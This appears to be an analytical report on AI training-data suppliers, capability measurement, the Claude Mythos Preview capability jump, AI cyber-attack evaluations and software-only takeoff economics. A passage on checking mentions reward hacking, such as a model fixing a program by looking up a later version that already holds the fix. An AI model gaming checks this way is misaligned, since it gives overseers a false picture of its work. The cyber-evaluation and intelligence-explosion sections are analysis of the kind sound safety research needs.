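A task therefore has to be hard for the model but not impossible. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. At a pass rate of 2.5 per cent, the model has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.975⁶⁴) and a 96 per cent chance in 128. Once the model passes about 70 per cent of the time, the developer may discard the task.

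Reasoning models changed what developers need from people. The model now generates much of the text it learns from, and people supply the problems and a way to check the answers. A model can attempt one problem thousands of times, but the problem stops being useful once the model can solve it reliably, so developers need a constant supply of harder ones.

Successful attempts can also serve as ordinary training text for another model to imitate. One supplier said that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues listed such model-generated data among the likely ways around the text shortage, although at the time it worked reliably only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where reasoning models began.

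### Who makes the tasks

For practical work, a model also needs somewhere to act. Suppliers build environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of Excel, Airbnb or a Bloomberg terminal, and write tasks to go with them. In a copy of Excel, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a correct one. A single environment of this kind can support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain collected these prices:

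| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power used to train on one task | about $2,400 |

A developer that wants a task or environment to itself pays four or five times as much.

Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 as a hiring tool, is one of the largest suppliers. It pays lawyers, doctors, researchers and other professionals to write tasks and judge answers. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley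 (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In November, Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Mercor's competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. Developers also make many tasks themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. A similar industry has grown up in China, six months to a year behind. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄 and 王, 2026) reports that a record of somebody using an application sells there for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a full record of a piece of office work for about 10,000 yuan.

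### How the ECI compares models

The repair was partial, but it might still have produced a jump. Single benchmarks are a poor way to find out, because models often approach full marks within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty:

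expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's slope is high if its questions are all about equally hard. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50 per cent, one with 3 should score 88 per cent, and one with 4 should score 98 per cent. The step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, but it adds only 10 points to the score instead of 38, so a harder benchmark is needed to measure it.

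Models can be compared without running every model on every benchmark. An early model would score zero on the hardest mathematics benchmark and a recent one nearly full marks on an easy one, but models in between have been tested on both hard and easy benchmarks, which links the two ends of the scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used software to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced those scores.

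The published ECI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Ho and colleagues also matched their results to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in about half of its attempts. By their formula, each additional ECI point corresponds to tasks about 17 per cent longer.

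One number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If a developer improves only one kind of ability, the ECI will understate the change in that ability and overstate the change in everything else.

### A small jump and a steeper slope

Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by about 14. By the time-horizon formula, the first rate corresponds to tasks growing 2.5 times longer each year, and the second to tasks growing nearly 9 times longer.

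The trend jumped in level as well as becoming steeper. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the two lines stood at 132.6 and 137.3, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' method gives nearly the same answer. The previous record was 130.0, and o1-mini scored 136.6 less than three months later. Gaining those 6.6 points at the old rate would have taken just over a year, so o1-mini came about ten months early, far short of the ten years needed for a moderate discontinuity.

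At the time, o1-mini might have seemed like an unusually good model on the old trend. Its score was within Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the next record-setting model without reasoning, which ran from about 127 to 138. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, above the top of the range, which was then about 139.

The change in slope had a much larger effect over time. If both lines are extended to September 2026, they are about 20 points apart. The jump in level accounts for less than 5 of those points, and the steeper slope for the rest. The lower line is hypothetical by then, since Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

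A separate Epoch AI analysis, covering models from December 2021 to December 2025, put the break on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Its rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A jump in scores in September could easily have produced this earlier date, because the method required the two trend lines to meet at the break. It could not show a jump in level, so it had to bend the trend early to reach the higher scores that followed. The two lines in the later analysis, which did not have to meet, cross in early February 2024 if the steeper one is extended backwards. The April date is also very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

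Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real on four measures: the ECI, time horizons, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, the best overall fit used separate lines for models with and without reasoning, with a one-off jump for the reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence is stronger for acceleration than for a sharp break.

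WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have trained them for. But the results covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

### Causes other than data

Reasoning models use more computing power to answer each question, which can raise their scores without new training data. Around the time these models arrived, developers also put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, and Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major recent gains to this increase.

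The timing suggests that data had little to do with the first jump. Mathematics problems with known answers existed long before o1, and OpenAI added a way to learn from them at scale. Commercial training environments became a big business later. In September 2025, a year after o1, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Purchased tasks more plausibly help explain why the steeper slope has lasted.

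Mercor has published a small experiment on this. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for further training of Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16 to 27 per cent. At the prices above, the tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, and the computing power about $4.6 million. Mercor sells such tasks, so it has a strong incentive to publicise a success. The result also can't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the computing power, because tasks are useless without computing power to train on them, and extra computing power is wasted on tasks that a model always fails or always passes.

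The benchmarks are another reason for caution, because the three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. Progress in fields such as law or management may have sped up much less. That pattern is consistent with the idea that checkable tasks drove the acceleration, but developers could have produced much the same pattern by using more computing power on the fields they cared about.

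### What lags now, and who controls it

Reliable checking is now the scarce part of training data. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, and that the main bottleneck is managing them and maintaining quality as the work grows. Some contractors have a language model do their work. Many simulated websites are too buggy to be useful. Models also find ways to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to fix a program may look up a later version that already contains the fix.

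Even well-known tests have this problem. According to 黄 and 王, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, after a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59 per cent. Chinese developers have started to test whether the data they buy improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers. Checking is harder still for work with no single right answer, such as designing a program that is easy to maintain.

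Spending suggests that data is still not the tightest limit overall. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that developers spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It has not reversed, as OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, many times the sum that Anthropic discussed for environments. But spending may understate how much data limits developers, because good quality control takes time and skilled managers as well as money.

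No single company could cut off the supply of tasks. When Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, it could still turn to other suppliers or make its own tasks. The US government could do more to restrict Chinese developers. Forbes reported that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though this figure comes second-hand from two entrepreneurs. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that existing law allows the government to stop these sales. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is looking for more Chinese customers. A ban would probably delay Chinese developers without stopping them, since they could buy from Chinese suppliers that are at most about a year behind.

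Control over model-generated data is more concentrated, because few companies have models good enough to teach others. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' answers to train outside models. These limits can slow competitors that learn from the leading models, but both companies can still train on their own models' output.

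## Claude Mythos Preview: measuring one jump

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate for a sudden jump in AI capability since the first reasoning models. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic placed it above the company's earlier capability trend. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations because it thought the model was too good at attacking software to release more widely.

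### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the calculation exactly, and the scores don't match those that Epoch AI publishes. For the trend, Anthropic uses each model's best setting and leaves out models that did not set a company record.

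To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic repeats the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. In June 2026 it gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95 per cent range of 156.2 to 162.8. The range is wide because few benchmarks were still hard enough to test the model properly. It also doesn't account for any bias in the whole collection towards skills that Anthropic trains for, because all 100 repeats would share it.

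To test for acceleration, Anthropic chooses an earlier model as the break, fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, lists the slopes:

| Model chosen as the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
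| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio varies so much because the second line covers very little time. A model that scores six points above its old trend adds 36 points a year to the slope if the break came two months earlier, but only 18 if it came four months earlier. The ratio of 4.3 comes from the break at Opus 4.6, which leaves two months for the second line. The distance between Mythos Preview and the old line is a steadier measure because it doesn't require a second line.

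### From points to months

An outside analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, converts the jump into time in two ways, and a reader's comment on it supplies the figures for a third:

- On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the old rate, a gain of 8 points would take 8 ÷ 15.7 × 12 = 6.1 months.
- Two months at 4.3 times the old rate is worth 8.6 months, which gives the analysis its title.
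- The comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year. That is 5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 = 5.1 months ahead of the trend.

The first two figures include the two months that actually passed. With those two months subtracted, Mythos Preview came about four months early by the first method and six and a half by the second. The second method is the least reliable, because a rate of 67.4 points a year would give 11 points in two months, and the graph shows only about 8. Five months early is a reasonable central estimate, and the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's own score gives a range of three to nine months.

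That is about half of o1-mini's ten months and far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Still, if Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, 5.8 points correspond to tasks 2.5 times as long (1.17 to the power of 5.8).

Measurements of task length roughly agree. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd predicted from the index that Mythos Preview would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about six hours, compared with one hour for Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. This was well short of Todd's prediction, but still a fast rise. Task length tripled in two months, which would have taken five or six at the previous rate of doubling every three to four months.

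### Five explanations

Todd and others proposed several causes, which lead to different expectations for the models that came next:

| Explanation | What later models should do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic trained a much larger model | Keep the gain, then improve at the old rate |
| Anthropic was catching up with rivals | Keep the gain, then improve at the industry's rate |
| Better training gave the model general skills for long tasks | Keep accelerating, mainly on long tasks |
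| AI sped up Anthropic's research | Move further above the old line each time |
| The score was noise | Fall back to the old line |

The evidence that Mythos Preview was a larger model was mostly its price. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ calculations to train it. That would be close to the industry's long-term trend, though it could have been an unusually big step for Anthropic.

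Catching up explains Mythos Preview's gain in mathematics, but in programming Anthropic moved well ahead of its competitors. *System Card* (be7a, 2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, lists scores for both. On problems from the US mathematics olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 98 per cent, up from 42 for Opus 4.6, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already reached 95. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Mythos Preview scored 78 per cent, while Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 53 and 58.

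Anthropic denied that AI assistance had caused the jump. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them much. The company calls this its most direct evidence but admits it is also the hardest to share, because the advances are secret. It also says any help would have come from earlier, weaker models. Staff at first claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, but the contributions looked smaller once Anthropic checked them.

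### The models that came next

Anthropic recalculates all its scores whenever it adds models and benchmarks, so only scores from the same calculation are comparable. It published the score for Opus 5 over the summer and new figures with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Score when first reported | Score in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 159.5 |
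| Claude Opus 5 | summer | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 162.0 |

In the June calculation, Mythos 5 was 2.4 points ahead of Mythos Preview after nine weeks, a rate of about 14 points a year. In the September calculation, Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 after another twelve weeks, or 11 points a year. Both rates are close to the old trend. The total gain over those 21 weeks was about 5 points, compared with nearly 12 if the gentlest slope in the system card had continued and 27 if the steepest had.

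Noise in a single score is unlikely to explain the jump, because the later Mythos models also stayed above the old trend line. If each model were greatly speeding up work on the next, the later models should have risen further above that line, but they didn't. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time event that moved the whole trend line up. The error ranges allow a mild change in slope, but not the fourfold one.

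Anthropic's smaller models help to separate the other explanations. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend line, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend, as we would expect if the jump came from model size. But Opus 5 later matched the Mythos models. Price has also become weaker evidence of size. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Mythos 5 cost about half as much as Mythos Preview, even though it scored higher. The best explanation is probably a larger model combined with a research advance that Anthropic later applied more widely.

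This resembles the repair of a lagging part, after which a system makes one quick gain and then returns to its usual pace. But Anthropic hasn't said what the advance was, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it fixed a problem that was already holding the models back.

METR's findings are broadly consistent with the index. It judged Mythos 5 roughly on trend. Mythos 5.1 was above trend at speeding up the training of a small language model, but METR suspected that Anthropic had trained it on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still worse than experts at open-ended research, and METR thought it probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. In the most extreme scenario in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which the article called unlikely, models would be completing tasks worth more than five years of human work by the end of 2026.

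A weaker version of the research explanation is still possible. Anthropic says that using its own models has been a key factor in keeping up the current rate of progress. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance could be keeping the line straight when it would otherwise flatten. The index can't show whether this is happening, because it records only the result. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold. Mowshowitz called the new model "moderately more capable" than the last, which doesn't suggest a second jump of the same size.

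### How a small gain completes an attack

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest why a gain of only five or six months might justify withholding a model. The first tests in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* are isolated challenges in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, its results on isolated tasks were broadly similar to those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

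Mythos Preview did much better in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22, a rise of 38 per cent. Yet Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had ever done. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

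When a task has many steps, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing the whole task. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time will complete all of them in 3 per cent of its attempts (0.9³²). At 96 per cent per step, it will complete them all in 27 per cent. This calculation is only a rough guide to AISI's test, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one.

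ExploitBench, a benchmark that Anthropic used on its later models, shows the same effect. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The benchmark has 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and it divides an attack on each into 16 stages. Anthropic gave each model ten attempts per flaw. In half of the attempts, it urged the model to continue if it stopped early. The averages below come from those attempts, and the last column covers all 410.

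| Model | Average stages reached, out of 16 | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 132 |

Mythos 5 got about twice as far as Opus 4.8 on average but produced 66 times as many complete exploits. Counting only complete exploits makes progress look more sudden than it was, but it is still the right count for judging the danger, because an attacker gains little from a partial exploit.

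AISI's tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They therefore show that Mythos Preview could take over small, poorly protected networks, but not that it could take over a well-defended one. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving near that limit.

Overall hacking skill rose about as much as the general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The trend had already been getting steeper. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, between November 2025 and February 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for these skills from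 eight months to 4.7, and both models then beat the faster rate.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch AI found much less evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding new ones. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one.

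Exploits can still make the search for flaws more productive, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to check each report. The maintainer then spends 20 hours for each real flaw if one report in 20 is correct, but only four hours if one in four is. Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. For many software projects, the lagging part may have been the time people needed to check AI's reports.

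### Nine weeks of restricted access

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies and open-source developers that wanted to secure their own software. The programme offered up to $100 million of free use. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. Anthropic monitored the partners' use for abuse but didn't block their requests.

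This was a control point held by one company, Anthropic, which owned the model and could decide who used it without asking a regulator or a competitor.

The partners appear to have used the time well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said such models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Some of this increase must come from the money spent on searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

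The full restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block dangerous requests, and kept the less restricted version for approved users. It later let everyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in November anyone could use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

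Competition would have limited what a longer restriction could achieve. By mid-May, AISI was already comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and by Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's model was only about four months behind in hacking skill. Once a rival sells something similar, withholding a model protects fewer people and loses its owner more business. Anthropic's decision also didn't slow development. Its staff kept using Mythos Preview in their own work, and the model's successor was ready within those nine weeks.

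Nobody knows how much damage attackers would have done with immediate access. The defenders had probably not finished by June, when Fable 5 came out, because the number of flaws they made public was still rising that month. But organisations often publish a flaw some time after finding it, so the defenders had found some of June's flaws while access was still restricted.

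## AI systems doing AI research

Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, about three months before the public could use a comparable model. Using AI to do AI research is the main challenge to the comparison with electrification. Electric motors helped factories make electrical equipment, but people had to think of every improvement, including the transformer, the demand meter and the large turbine. If AI can do some of that thinking, each repair to the system might make the next one quicker.

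### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives measurements from inside the company, where its Claude models now write most of the code.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | a few per cent, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day | level from 2021 to 2024 | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
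| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small AI training program | about 3-fold, May 2025 | about 52-fold, April 2026 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same training program four times as fast. But the program has a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training.

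Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. However, people are bad at judging this. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Newer models seem to help, but METR (2026) found that its trial method had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

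Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. The estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI hasn't sped up anything else they do. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, research output per person rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. The answer barely changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that nobody much needs. The rise in code is also evidence that code can partly substitute for other work. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much of it.

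Humans still make most of the decisions about what to investigate. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

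AI can do more when people choose the problem and how to score the results. In one project, Anthropic asked how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

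Anthropic also experienced a small version of Hughes's cascade. Claude began writing code faster than people could review it, so review became the lagging part. Anthropic then had Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. AI caused this lag and then helped fix it, whereas the generators in Chicago could not fix the lags they caused. People still have to review code, though, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

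### The case for a software-only takeoff

In a software-only takeoff, AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, on existing chips. Forethought, a research group whose members include Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, has developed the argument for such a takeoff in detail. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI able to do all AI research could produce better AI, which would do the research faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its scenario *AI 2027* around the same loop, with superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027.

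The argument depends on how research affects software efficiency, which is higher when a given result takes less computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

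Forethought's researchers use the letter r for the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1, so that each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The work needed for the next doubling also grows, because the easiest ideas have gone, and it grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). So:

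time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The table starts from a doubling in nine months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Second | 6.4 | 9 | 12 |
| Third | 4.5 | 9 | 16 |
| Fourth | 3.2 | 9 | 22 |
| Fifth | 2.3 | 9 | 30 |
| Time for a 32-fold gain | 25 months | 45 months | 89 months |

With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 31 months, which is impossible. Any real acceleration has to stop when software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden therefore model the distance to those limits, along with the initial speed-up from automation and the loss of efficiency when many researchers work in parallel.

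Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1, so showing that the loop will die out does not show that the takeoff will be slow. Suppose r is 0.7, but automation makes the research workforce ten times as productive at the start. The first doubling then takes 0.9 months, the next takes 1.2, and almost six fit into the first year. That is more than four years of progress at the old rate, though the pace is already falling. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a fuller model that gives a similar result, 3.5 years of progress in the first year, also with r at 0.7 and no new chips.

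Cunningham and colleagues separate two effects inside the loop. Better software changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also makes AI more capable, which speeds up the search. They measure each step by its elasticity, here the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if:

direct effect + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

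For instance, suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and 1 per cent better software makes AI 0.4 per cent more capable. If each 1 per cent of capability speeds up research by 1 per cent, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9, and growth fades. If each 1 per cent of capability speeds up research by 1.5 per cent, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.1, and growth accelerates. A modest change in how useful AI is to researchers can therefore move the system across the threshold.

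For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, they calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. Over five points, productivity would rise by about half, but it would need to double. So they don't think AI progress is sustaining its own acceleration yet, though the effect has been getting stronger. Two of the team add, in a note for METR (2026), that their calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

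### Experiments need computing power

The main reply is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If thought and experiments can't replace each other, a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for computers, and computing power would be the next lagging part. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well staff and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per employee, the two must be fairly good substitutes.

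Whitfill and Wu obtained two contradictory answers:

- **Counting raw computing power,** the elasticity of substitution was 2.58. When computing power became 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee.
- **Counting experiments close to the size of the newest models,** the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

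The estimates differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper but the newest models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. This looks like a switch to a cheaper input if the estimate uses the price of computing power, but if it uses the price of a large experiment, it looks as though companies had to keep buying experiments even as they became more expensive.

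In the constant-elasticity formula with equally important inputs, a thousandfold rise in research labour alone would raise research output about 330-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, but would not raise it at all at an elasticity of zero. Whitfill and Wu conclude that with an elasticity below 1, a software-only explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could have caused one without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

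The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, counted all employees because they couldn't separate out the researchers, and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio came from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The fixed ratio especially weakens the second estimate, because it sets the number of possible large experiments in advance and leaves little for prices to explain. Whitfill later pointed out that the first estimate omits progress in algorithms and so understates how much cheaper computing power became.

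Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the shortage of computing power. Better software reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but this helps only if researchers can learn from experiments smaller than their newest models. If each experiment has to be as large as the newest model, better software improves the experiments and the model equally, and the same chips allow no more experiments than before.

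*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on whether small experiments are enough. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of model, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped.

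Much of the missing progress appeared only at larger scale. The older model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design for language before the transformer, which almost all current language models use. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing power in use by 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. They attribute 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

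Some ideas bring much larger gains to someone with a large data centre, which supports the view that computing power will hold back AI systems that do research. But small experiments did show that the transformer was better, though they understated its advantage. An AI that could judge which small results would grow with scale would need fewer large tests. The evidence also covers only the first stage of training and models far smaller than commercial ones, so the estimates of the largest gains are extrapolations.

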